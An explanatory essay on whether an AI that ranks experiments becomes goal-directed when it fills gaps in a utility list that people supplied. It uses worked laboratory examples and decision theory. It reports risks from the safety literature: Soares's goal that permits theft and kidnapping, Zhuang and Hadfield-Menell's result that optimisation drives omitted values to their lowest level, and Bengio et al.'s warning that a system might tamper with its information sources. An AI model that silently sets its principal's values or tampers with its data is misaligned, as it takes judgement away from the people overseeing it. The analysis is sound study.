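# Does filling gaps in a human-supplied utility make an experiment-ranking AI goal-directed?

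## The question and the terms it needs

Research groups can now propose far more experiments than they can run, and some use AI systems to choose among them. Such a system needs facts, especially a prediction of what each experiment would reveal. It also needs a statement of what the people in charge value, because data about a drug can't determine how much a month of delay matters. Because people supply this statement, it tends to have gaps.

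Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to develop or drop a new compound that might damage the liver. It initially considers the compound equally likely to be safe or toxic. It can run only one test before deciding, so it asks an AI system which test to run and supplies a list of costs and benefits. Developing a safe compound gains 100 units, developing a toxic one loses 100, and dropping the compound gains and loses nothing. Each test also has a price. The figures are illustrative.

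| Test | Price | Chance of a correct answer | Weeks | Mice | Score by the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer model | 1 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Cell assay | 10 | 80% | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Mouse study | 15 | 90% | 6 | 40 | 25 |

A test's score is how much it is expected to improve the laboratory's decision, minus its price. The mouse study scores five units higher than the cell assay, but it uses forty mice, and the list has no entry for animals. Subtracting more than an eighth of a unit per mouse would put the cell assay first. A program that simply adds up the entries subtracts zero for the mice, a value that nobody in the laboratory chose.

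What changes when a system goes from calculating with such a list to guessing what is missing from it, and why does that matter for AI safety?

One reason to care is that a person who checks the arithmetic in the table will find no mistake, whatever value the system has assumed for a mouse. Another is that people who think AI that gives advice is safer than AI that acts usually assume the advice rests on the user's own values. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a much larger version of the same omission, in which a superintelligent system is told only to find a process that removes cancer cells from a patient without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories across the biosphere or kidnapping people as test subjects. The laboratory's experiment-ranking system, unlike Soares's, does not act on its own conclusions,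 but it is not clear how much of the trouble that difference removes.

### The ranker and its inputs

An *experiment ranker* is an AI system that orders candidate experiments by expected value and leaves people to run them. Similar systems already exist in machine-learning research, where an experiment is often a training run. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), language models pick three of sixteen proposed changes to try. With research knowledge added, the gain they lost by missing the best candidate fell by 58.2% on average.

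The *principal* is the person or group whose values the ranker should use. For now, that is the head of the laboratory. The *supplied utility* is everything the principal has written down (costs, benefits and constraints), treated as a rule that scores each outcome. *Expected value* is the average of those scores, weighted by each outcome's probability. Developing the compound untested has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, no better than dropping it. After a clean result from the mouse study, the chance of safety is 90%, and the expected value of developing rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80.

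A ranking can be correct under the supplied utility and still serve the principal badly. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) separates two questions for an auditor: whether the chosen experiment is the best one under the declared utility, and whether that utility suits the purpose. In one of the paper's trials, on noisy handwritten-digit data, scripted policies chose tests to identify which of six classifier set-ups they faced. The policy that followed the declared score identified the right set-up 84.3% of the time, while a policy that followed expected information gain (the expected drop in uncertainty) did so 92.3% of the time with the same amount of calibration data.

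### Three kinds of gap

A *gap* is a place where the supplied utility does not determine the ranking. Not every omission is a gap. The laboratory's list also has no entry for the colour of the test tubes, but no plausible value for it would change the ranking.

The mice are a *missing term*, something the principal cares about that the list leaves out entirely. Missing terms are normal. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, then showed them a list of 28 and had them tick the relevant ones. The 62 students with usable answers ticked 13.6 on average, including 7.6 that they had not written down. Ticking a box takes little effort, so some of the ticks may mean little. But 71% of the students had overlooked at least one objective that they went on to rank in their own top five,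 which is stronger evidence that people leave out things they care about.

How much harm an omission does depends on how hard a system optimises for everything else. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that keeps optimising an objective covering only some of what its principal values, where more of one thing means less of another. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because any remaining amount could be traded for a little more of something the objective includes. The theorem concerns endless optimisation. A single ranking of three tests is far from that, though a laboratory that followed the same objective for years would be moving closer to it.

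An *ambiguous term* is on the list but has more than one reading. Suppose the head of the laboratory adds ten units for "the most promising test". If "promising" means most likely to give a correct answer, the ten units go to the mouse study, which then leads by fifteen. If it means most likely to produce a method the laboratory can reuse, they may go to the cell assay, which then leads by five. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) built systems that predict which candidate solution to a machine-learning problem is most promising before anyone runs them all. The better of their two versions raised a research agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.729. The benchmark defines "promising" in that work, but the liver laboratory has no benchmark to define it.

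In an *unstated trade-off*, both terms are clear but the rate of exchange between them is missing. The laboratory wants its answer to be both quick and reliable. The mouse study is right more often than the cell assay but takes five weeks longer. If each week of delay subtracts half a unit, the mouse study still ranks higher, but if it subtracts two units, the cell assay does. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) raises a similar conflict in allocating scarce research facilities, where the most informative experiment may not be the urgent one, and where a rare event with grave consequences can justify a study that would teach fairly little.

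*Filling a gap* means putting a value, or a probability distribution over values, where the principal gave none. A ranker could instead report the gap or ask about it. Language models often fill gaps unprompted. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) left requirements out of prompts and counted how often models satisfied them anyway. In 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably guess better. But the way a model fills gaps can change between versions. Between two versions of GPT-4o released a few months apart, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it. A ranker that chose a value for mice in May without reporting it could choose a different one in August, even if the principal's list had not changed.

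### Tools, agents and the parameter P

By one influential description, the laboratory's system is plainly a tool. The description dates from 2012, when Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. A tool has two steps:

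1. Calculate which action A gives the highest value of a parameter P, using an existing data set D.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well on P.

An agent takes the same first step but then executes A. Karnofsky's standard example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The ranker fits this pattern because it calculates and displays, and a technician decides whether to run the test.

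The description takes P as given. That is a mild assumption for route-finding, because a driver who wants to get somewhere usually wants to get there quickly. In the laboratory, P is the list, which is incomplete. Step 1 cannot produce a ranking until P contains some value for a mouse, even an accidental zero. A reader's comment under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* states the assumption explicitly, describing a tool as something like a decision procedure with no utility function attached, where the user provides new utility values for each run.

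An earlier version of the idea included a step for constructing P. In the emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky sketched the tool as a short program. The first line builds P, a utility function, from the user's input. The rest predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it and reports the highest-scoring action. Karnofsky described the first line as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants" and asked which parts of the program would be a concern. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, named the prediction function. He did not name the line that builds P, and the 2012 formula has no equivalent line.

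But gap-filling happens in that line. If the line only copies the list into the program, all of P comes from the principal. If it also works out what the principal would have written about mice, part of P is the machine's estimate, and the program does something that isn't in either of the two steps.

That extra work is usually called *value learning*, which means inferring what someone values from their statements, choices or answers. Past choices do not always reveal these values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a person who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. Similarly, a laboratory that has never worked with animals has had no occasion to show its values about mice.

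An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a human and a machine share one reward that only the human knows, and the machine acts to maximise it while learning what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out such a model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They caution that a robot that infers from someone's morning routine that they want coffee should help them get it without coming to want coffee for itself.

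A system is *goal-directed* if it chooses outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues identify goal-directedness by a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. They count a chess engine as goal-directed, and they also attribute a preference to a classifier that artificially puts double weight on one class. The classifier is a problem for the view that filling a gap is just bookkeeping, because a value placed on mice is also a weight. It is equally a problem for the view that filling gaps makes the AI goal-directed, because the values the principal wrote down are weights too.

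### Whose values, who chooses them, who acts

Some of the confusion about tools and agents comes from failing to distinguish whose values a system uses, who chooses those values, and who acts on the result.

So far this section has treated the head of the laboratory as the only principal, which is a simplification. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that the principal could be the user, the designer, the company a system works for, or someone the system affects. The laboratory's funder may value animals more than its head does, and a patient waiting for the drug may value them less. LaCroix argues that a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently but still be misaligned because it serves one group's goals to another's detriment. More accurate guessing does not help with this, because someone still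 has to say whose values the guess should match.

Values can also reach the ranking by different routes. Suppose the head of the laboratory would have subtracted a fifth of a unit of utility per mouse if she had thought of it, and the ranker guesses a fifth. The cell assay comes first whether she supplies the number or the ranker guesses it, and the values are hers in both cases. But when the ranker guesses, she doesn't choose the number or have the chance to look at it and decide that it is too low.

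Who acts is a third question, and the only one of the three that Karnofsky's second step settles. Fornasiere and colleagues also distinguish the actions available to a system from its goals. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories, which select, run and analyse physical experiments by themselves within a defined domain. Given a complete list of values, such a laboratory would act without choosing any of its own. When a ranker guesses the value to place on a mouse, a technician still decides whether to run the test, but the ranker has set part of the standard that put the test at the top.

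## Ranking experiments when the utility is complete

When the principal has written down every value that matters, ranking experiments is arithmetic. Statisticians worked out the method in the 1950s and 1960s, starting from the idea that an experiment meant to help someone decide is worth running only if some result would change the decision.

The *value of information* of an experiment is the expected improvement in the principal's later decision, measured in units of the supplied utility. A ranker can calculate it in four steps:

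1. List the decisions the principal could take, the states the world could be in, the probability of each state, and the payoff of each decision in each state.
2. Find the decision with the highest expected payoff today.
3. Go through the experiment's possible results. For each one, update the probabilities and find the best decision given that result. Then average the expected payoffs of those decisions, giving more weight to likelier results.
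4. Subtract the payoff found in step 2 from the average found in step 3.

Taking off the experiment's price gives its net value, which is the score in the liver-test table.

### One compound, three tests

Suppose the same laboratory has a second compound and doesn't know whether it works at all. It puts the probability that the compound works at 0.4. Developing the compound gains 100 units if it works and loses 60 if it doesn't, while dropping it has a value of 0. These figures are again illustrative. Developing it today has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−60) = 4, which is slightly better than dropping it. Without a test, the laboratory should therefore go ahead, even though the compound will probably fail.

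The laboratory can run one of three tests first.

Test A costs 20 units and is always right. With probability 0.4 it shows that the compound works, and the laboratory develops it and gains 100. Otherwise the laboratory drops the compound and gains nothing. The average gain is 40, which is 36 more than the 4 the laboratory can expect without the test. Subtracting the test's cost of 20 leaves a net value of 16.

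Test B costs 8 units and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the compound works. It gives a positive result 44% of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). A positive result raises the chance that the compound works to about 73%, which makes the expected value of developing it about 56.4 units. A negative result lowers the chance to about 14%. Developing the compound would then have an expected loss of about 37 units, so the laboratory drops it. The average over both results is 24.8 units, which is 20.8 more than the 4 units expected without a test. Subtracting the test's cost of 8 leaves a net value of 12.8.

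Test C costs 5 units and reveals which of four equally likely mechanisms is at work in the compound. Suppose the mechanism is unrelated to whether the compound works and does not affect the payoffs. The laboratory would then develop the compound whatever the result, so the value of information is zero and the net value is −5.

The ranker therefore puts A first, then B, then running no test, then C. Test A leads B by only 3.2 units, so an extra deduction of more than that from A's score, perhaps for animals missing from the list, would put B first.

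Even a test that bears on whether the compound works can be worth nothing. Suppose a fourth test were right 52% of the time. A negative result would lower the chance of success to about 38%, but developing the compound would still have a positive expected value, so the laboratory would develop it anyway. A negative result would change the decision only if the test were more than about 52.6% accurate. No test of this compound could be worth more than Test A's 36 units, because Test A is always right. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, puts a similar limit on what to pay an economist for an imperfect market forecast. The decision is worth 822 with the forecast and 580 without it, so the forecast is worth at most 242.

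All of this assumes the laboratory will make the best decision once it has the result. If the head of the laboratory is attached to the compound and would develop it even after a negative result from Test A, the test doesn't change the decision and its net value is −20.

### The general formula

The four steps are a special case of a formula that covers any experiment and any utility:

U(e) = Σ p(r, s | e) × u(e, r, s)

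Here e is an experiment, r is a result it could have, and s is a state of the world. p(r, s | e) is the joint probability of r and s if the laboratory runs e, and u is the utility of that combination. The sum runs over every pair of result and state, and it becomes an integral when the quantities are continuous. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace the formula to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley and also point to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, now in print as *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000). According to its foreword, the book was meant to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable on ordinary sampling problems.

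For the laboratory, u is the payoff in state s of the best decision after result r, minus the price of e. Test A scores 0.4 × (100 − 20) + 0.6 × (0 − 20) = 20. Subtracting the 4 units the laboratory can expect without a test gives 16, as before. The ranker subtracts the same 4 from every test, so the subtraction does not change their order.

The formula leaves u open. Someone has to choose it, and the choice need not involve a later decision at all.

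### Information gain is a utility too

Information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty, whether or not anyone uses the answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible states, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Four equally likely mechanisms have two bits, and Test C removes both. Test A removes all the uncertainty about whether the compound works, which is slightly less than one bit because the odds are not quite even.

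| Test | Price | Net value | Information gain (bits) | Bits per unit of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| B | 8 | 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| C | 5 | −5 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Ranking the tests by information puts Test C first, though it is the worst one for the decision. Accounting for price increases its lead. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026), which grades experiments designed by AI research agents, divides each experiment's information gain by its cost and gives a zero to any the agent can't afford. By that measure, Test C scores about eight times as high as Test A.

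Information gain is one more choice of u in the general formula, so it is not a neutral option. It values every bit equally, whatever the bit is about. Somebody also has to choose which unknown the bits should be about. If the laboratory counts only bits about whether the compound works, Test C scores zero and drops to last place. Huan and colleagues show how much this choice can matter with a simulated substance that spreads from a hidden source. The best place for a single sensor when the aim is to locate the source differs markedly from the best place when the aim is to predict the later concentration at a particular spot.

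Ranking experiments by information gain is reasonable when the aim is knowledge. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, quote Lindley's description of experiments whose purpose "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A university group that studies how such compounds act but will never develop one might reasonably run Test C. Gautheron and colleagues used information gain to choose questions in an ability test, where the aim is to learn about the person answering, and needed 30–40% fewer questions.

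A stronger argument starts from the observation in Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) that a scientist usually has no clear idea of the utility of the results. The paper then shows that maximising expected information is itself a case of maximising expected utility. It does this by treating the report of one's beliefs as the decision. A recent essay with the same title goes through the proof.

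The scientist has to report a probability for each hypothesis and gets a score that depends on which one is true. Bernardo requires the score to be *proper*, meaning that the scientist expects to do best by reporting honestly, and *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the true hypothesis. If the score is also smooth enough, it has to be the logarithm of that probability, up to a constant multiplier and a term that the report cannot affect. The expected improvement in a logarithmic score is the information gain, up to the same multiplier. With Test C, the best report beforehand is a quarter on each mechanism, which scores log₂(1/4) = −2. Afterwards the scientist puts probability 1 on the right mechanism and scores 0, so the improvement is 2, which matches the test's two bits.

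The requirement of honest reporting is easy to defend. The essay concedes that locality is harder to motivate. Oddly, locality means that two scientists who gave the true answer the same probability get the same score, even if one put the rest on near misses and the other on wild errors. The bigger limitation for the laboratory is that the head of the lab isn't reporting beliefs. She has to decide whether to develop the compound or drop it, and she has already said what each outcome is worth to her.

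*ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) proves a more general link between measures of uncertainty and penalties on later decisions. If a measure of uncertainty comes from a proper score, choosing experiments to reduce it is the best policy under at least one such penalty. Conversely, every penalty that meets the paper's conditions corresponds to at least one proper score. For information gain, the standard matching penalty is the log loss, which is Bernardo's score with the sign reversed. A person who ranks by information gain has therefore picked a utility, even if they never wrote one down. This also helps explain why information gain did better in Guo's trials, since identifying a classifier set-up is close to reporting a belief.

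One compromise is to add information gain to expected utility, which is roughly how Gautheron and colleagues score each design, using a method called active inference. This requires deciding how many units of utility a bit of information is worth. In the laboratory, Test C would come first only if a bit were worth more than about 20 units. The head's list doesn't include this trade-off, so the compromise leaves a gap in a utility that was complete.

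Information gain is still a reasonable objective for a machine meant to find things out, and current systems can pursue it well. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a language model, Ibis0, that estimates how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty. Choosing experiments by those estimates yielded about 2.5 times as much information as using the best prompted frontier model, although the two approaches tied on one data set, Tahoe. When the researchers asked Ibis0 directly which experiment to run, it did no better than other models asked the same way.

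### Rankers built around the decision

Recent work on decision-focused design again includes the later decision in the calculation. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (Huang, Acerbi and colleagues, 2024) defines *Decision Utility Gain* as the expected utility of the best decision after a result, minus the expected utility of the best decision before it. Averaged over results, this gain is the value of information calculated in the four steps. The gain from a single result can be negative. If Test A shows that the compound fails, the laboratory's expected utility falls from 4 units to 0, a gain of −4. If it shows that the compound works, the gain is 96. The average gain is 0.4 × 96 + 0.6 × (−4) = 36.

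Huang and colleagues add speed and the ability to plan ahead. They train one neural network with two outputs, one to propose the next experiment and the other to predict outcomes so that the program can choose a decision. The training reward also counts gains from later experiments, which matters once a laboratory can run more than one test. Running Test B first, and Test A only after a positive result, has a net value of 11.2, so the second test costs more than it adds here, but it could be worthwhile at other prices.

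In one trial, the network chose which simulated patients' records to look up before picking one of four treatments for a new patient. Across 100 new patients, it picked the right treatment significantly more often than the alternative methods did, including some that also targeted the decision. Huang and colleagues warn that performance could suffer if the utility changes after training. A laboratory head who revised the cost of a failed compound could redo the four steps in a minute, but might have to retrain a network like this one.

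How much the two objectives differ in the experiments they favor depends on the problem. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) simulates an epidemic in which officials can count infections on only one day before setting quarantine rates. Its method, GoBOED, chooses the day that leads to the lowest expected cost of quarantine while keeping a 90% chance of meeting the safety constraints. Information gain was highest on day 5, but the near-optimal days for the quarantine decision were about 7 to 11. In a second case, on drug dosing, information gain was highest for a blood measurement at hour 17, within the near-optimal window of roughly hours 15 to 23. Choosing by information gain would have lost little there, though measuring near the end of the window generally allowed a smaller dose.

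Go and colleagues also prove a general version of the Test C result. If the constraints depend linearly on only some combinations of the unknowns, reducing uncertainty about anything else does not change the chosen design. They have no proof for the non-linear case and rely on the simulations.

Specialists had written this problem out in full mathematical detail, but its utility still had a gap. In some simulated cases no quarantine rate or dose could satisfy the constraints, so there was no cost to enter. Go and colleagues filled the gap by giving those cases the average cost of the others, and left a more principled penalty for later work. This choice may have made little difference to the results.

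Rossa and colleagues' method, Action-BED, trains two networks together. One chooses the experiments, the other makes the decision that follows, and training reduces the expected loss from that decision. In one trial, the program could uncover five small patches of a handwritten digit and then had to name it. Action-BED was right on 97.4% of test images. An older method that chose patches for what they revealed about the digit's identity scored 95.1%, and another that chose them for what they revealed about the whole image scored 81.8%. The older methods differ from Action-BED in other ways too, so what each method was trying to optimize may not explain the entire gap.

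A trial on a pendulum with unknown physical properties shows how closely the experiments follow the values. Rossa and colleagues trained one version of Action-BED to minimise ordinary squared error and another to minimise a weighted error that gave some properties more importance. On ordinary error, in thousandths, the first version scored 6.0 and the second 9.8. On weighted error the second did better, scoring 3.5 to the first's 4.9.

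Action-BED does not always perform best. When the task was to find two hidden signal sources, ALINE, which was trained to gain information, had less than half of Action-BED's squared error, though it used about 2.5 times the computing time. With a different loss, Action-BED gained more information than the methods designed to maximise it. This slightly strange result suggests that some of Action-BED's advantage comes from its objective being easier to optimise, apart from being more relevant.

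All of these methods need a person to say what the experiment is for. In Yu, Tutunov and colleagues' *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial for laboratory scientists, the researcher first defines what can vary, what the constraints are and what to maximise or minimise.

### An experiment generator that takes no payoffs

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called the Scientist AI that skips this step. It would explain the world and answer questions without having goals of its own. In the paper's research cycle, the system forms several competing theories from data. An *experiment generator* then proposes experiments that would help tell the theories apart. People run or simulate the experiments, and the results go back into the data.

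The generator samples experiments instead of listing them in order, because there are too many possible experiments to list. The more information an experiment is expected to give about the theories, the more likely the generator is to propose it. If an experiment's probability were proportional to its expected information in bits, the generator would propose Test C 62% of the time, Test A 30% and Test B 8%.

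To train the generator efficiently, Bengio and colleagues would first train a second network to estimate information gain from imaginary experiments. For each training example, they would sample a candidate experiment, a theory that the system considers plausible, and a result that the experiment could give if the theory were true. The network's target is the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability under that theory to its overall probability. For Test C, the result that matches the true mechanism has probability 1 under the right theory and 1/4 overall, so the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is two bits.

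The design has no input for a user's payoffs. Values come in through a *guardrail*, a separate check that estimates the probability that a proposed experiment would cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. The guardrail can block a dangerous or unethical experiment, but it does not reorder the safe ones, and it would not stop the laboratory from spending five units on Test C.

Information gain is a sensible choice for a system meant to find the best theory, as in Lindley's case, and it does not require the system to infer what anyone wants. But someone still has to decide which theories to tell apart. The generator will usually favour Test C if the theories differ in mechanism as well as in whether the compound works, but never if they differ only in whether it works. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system that designs experiments to reduce uncertainty might tamper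 with its sources of information. They propose excluding such plans from the experiment's scope and having the system reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect.

### What the ranking asserts

A ranking under a complete utility is a conditional claim that Test A comes first given these probabilities, payoffs and prices. Anyone with the same inputs can check it, whether or not the calculation behind it counts as goal-directed. Three tests can be checked by hand. Checking a trained network takes more work, but Rossa and colleagues did a version of this. They used one common decision procedure to judge the experiments each method had chosen, and the methods ranked in the same order as before.

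People can accept the claim and still disagree about what to do. Suppose the laboratory's funder thinks that a failed compound would lose 30 units, not 60. Developing it untested is then worth 22, Test A has a net value of −2 and Test B of −1.6, and the best course is to run no test. The funder disagrees with the head of the laboratory about one number on the list she wrote, but has found no mistake in the ranker's work.

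## Finding the gaps and ranking without filling them

The funder and the head of the laboratory disagreed about a number on her list, but a missing number is harder to notice. Suppose Test A uses 40 animals, Tests B and C use none, and the list has no entry for animals. A ranker that works only from the list puts A first with 16 units and B second with 12.8, and its output doesn't look incomplete.

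### How to find a gap

The ranker can find out whether a missing entry matters by varying its value and checking whether the order changes. Let w be the number of units to subtract for each animal. Test A is then worth 16 − 40w, and Test B is still worth 12.8. The two are equal when w = 0.08, with A ranked first below that value and B above it. Reasonable people could put w on either side of 0.08, so the missing entry is a gap.

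Many missing entries couldn't plausibly change the ranking. Suppose Test A also uses ten more kilowatt-hours of electricity than Test B, and the list doesn't include a cost for electricity. The order would change only if a kilowatt-hour cost more than 0.32 units. At that rate, 25 kilowatt-hours would cost as much as all of Test B, which is implausible, so the laboratory can safely leave electricity out.

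An ambiguous term such as "the most promising test" has no single number to vary, so the ranker has to redo the calculation for each possible meaning.

Varying one quantity at a time can miss gaps that change the ranking only in combination. Suppose Test A takes five weeks longer than Test B and the list doesn't assign a value to time either. Subtracting 0.05 units per animal reduces A's lead of 3.2 units by 2, and so does subtracting 0.4 units per week. A stays ahead after either subtraction alone, but both together put B ahead by 0.8. A ranker that varied the two penalties separately, up to these amounts, would wrongly report that neither mattered.

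### Ranking without a value for animals

Once the ranker has found the gap, it could guess w or use a probability distribution over w. It can also do several useful things without doing either.

The simplest option is to report that Test A ranks first if an animal is worth less than 0.08 units, and Test B if it is worth more. The head of the laboratory then only has to judge whether an animal is worth more or less than 0.08 units, without giving an exact figure. That is still an odd question, so it helps to restate it in terms of animals and failed compounds. A failed compound loses 60 units, the same as 750 animals at 0.08 units each. If she would rather have a compound fail than use 750 animals, she should run Test B.

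The threshold is only as reliable as the other inputs. In this example it is a fifth of the probability that the compound works, at least for probabilities near the laboratory's 0.4. The threshold would be 0.06 if the true probability were 0.3, and 0.1 if it were 0.5. Someone who values an animal at 0.07 units should check how likely the compound is to work before acting on the ranking.

A second possibility is to report the *Pareto front*, the set of options that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on both the score from the list and the number of animals used, and better on at least one of them. Test B beats both Test C and running no test, because it has a higher score and uses no more animals. That leaves A and B on the front. The ranker has eliminated two of the four options without any information about w, but it can't choose between the other two.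 It can't even establish that A is better than running no test, since A uses more animals.

Computing the front requires knowing which direction is better on each count. The direction is obvious for animals, but *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) mentions materials that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible, and drugs whose concentration in the blood should be near a target. A front computed as if more stiffness were always better would exclude the best material.

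A *partial order* ranks the pairs it can and leaves the rest unranked. It becomes more informative if the principal can give a range. Suppose the head is sure that w, the worth of an animal, is between 0 and 0.2 units. Test A is then worth at least 8 units, so it ranks above running no test, which ranks above Test C. A and B stay at the top, unranked against each other. If her range had gone above 0.4, A would no longer have been clearly better than running no test.

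Leaving A and B unranked can be accurate even when the ranker knows everything about the head's values. She may have forgotten to write down her rate of exchange between animals and money, or she may not have one, in which case the ranker has no number to guess. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to a machine that learns from her choices, because she may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. A laboratory that insists on a strict ranking may therefore get a ranker that treats her indecision as error.

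The drawback is practical. The laboratory can run only one test, and a partial order with two tests at the top doesn't say which.

### Minimax regret, and whether it fills the gap

The *minimax regret* rule does choose an option. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available option, given the true value of w. The rule finds each option's largest regret over the whole range of w and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

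| Option | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.08 | Score at w = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 16 | 12.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Test B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Test C | −5 | −5 | −5 | 21 |

If animals turn out to be worth nothing, choosing B leaves the laboratory 3.2 units worse off than choosing A. If they are worth 0.2 each, choosing A leaves it 4.8 units worse off than choosing B. The rule picks B without anyone having to choose a value for w.

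With two tests to compare and one unknown weight, minimax regret always gives the same answer as setting the weight to the middle of its range. Here the middle is 0.1, where A is worth 12 and B 12.8, so a ranker that applies the rule still makes the same recommendation as one that guessed 0.1. The answer also depends on where the range ends. If the head had said 0 to 0.15, A's largest regret would have been 2.8 and the rule would have picked A.

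The rule behaves more strangely with more tests, because adding one can change its recommendation even if it doesn't recommend the new test. Suppose the laboratory adds Test D, which is also always right and costs 17 units instead of 20, but uses 100 animals. Its score is 19 − 100w. If animals are worth nothing, D is now the best test, and B's regret rises to 6.2. A's largest regret is still 4.8, and D's is 13.8, so the rule switches from B to A. To switch to A by guessing, the ranker would have had to lower its guess from 0.1 to between 0.05 and 0.08, though the head has said nothing new about animals.

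Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made a related complaint about an older rule called minimax, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed the rule for cases where the probabilities are unknown, had shown that under fairly weak conditions it gives the same choice as expected-value reasoning with the least favourable probabilities. For the laboratory, no test does worse at any other value of w than at 0.2, so using minimax amounts to assuming w = 0.2. Jeffrey called the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He allowed that maximum caution is sometimes sensible, but thought an account of when it is sensible was missing.

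So minimax regret does fill the gap, although more openly than an unstated value of zero does. If the head chooses both the rule and the range, the judgement is hers, and a range is easier to give than an exact number. If the ranker chooses either one, it has indirectly picked a value for animals.

### Too many outcomes

These reports work well with three tests and one missing weight, but they quickly become harder to use as either number grows. With two missing weights, the threshold is a line on a graph (40w + 5v = 3.2, if v is the value of a week). With five, it is a surface in five dimensions, which nobody can picture. A hundred candidate experiments form 4,950 pairs, and each pair can have its own threshold.

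The Pareto front also grows as counts are added, because an experiment that scores well on even one count is hard to beat on all of them. If a hundred experiments had independent random scores on each count, about 5 would be on the front with two counts, 14 with three and 44 with five. Real outcomes are often related, which can make the front smaller or larger, but a ranker that returns 44 of a hundred experiments hasn't narrowed the choice much. Splitting one count into two can also enlarge the front. If the laboratory lists price separately from the value of information, "no test" returns to the front because no experiment costs less.

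Lin and colleagues raise this problem for experiments with several outcomes. People often can't state a complete trade-off, but they are usually interested in only part of the Pareto front, so mapping all of it wastes experiments. Lin and colleagues therefore ask the person to compare pairs of outcomes and learn a utility from the answers, which means the ranker fills the gap instead of reporting it.

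Reporting only the gaps that affect the top of the list is a partial remedy that stops short of this. The laboratory doesn't need to know what would move an experiment from 60th to 58th. But this remedy relies on the ranker having included everything that might affect the top.

### What a missed gap does

If nobody has thought of the animals, the ranker in effect sets w to zero. The resulting loss depends on which tests are available. Suppose an animal is worth 0.2 units to the head of the laboratory. With only the original tests available, the ranker recommends A over B, and she loses 4.8 units compared with running B. With Test D available, the ranker puts D first because its score on the list is 19. Its real value to her is −1, so she loses 13.8 units compared with running B. With more tests to choose from, the ranker has more chances to find one that scores well because it uses up something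 the list doesn't count.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that omissions like this are unavoidable, as they are in contracts. A contract relies on a structure outside the document to make up for what it leaves out. The laboratory's list has no such structure unless somebody provides one.

How bad can it get? In the model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use, as described earlier, every omitted attribute falls to its lowest level if the process settles. Their main theorem goes further. It gives conditions under which the principal ends up below any level of utility one cares to name, however low:

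- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before it hits a floor.
- The machine keeps going until its own objective is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.

The first condition tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but they give it only the first two because the others are hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. It eventually drops below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the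 designers choose.

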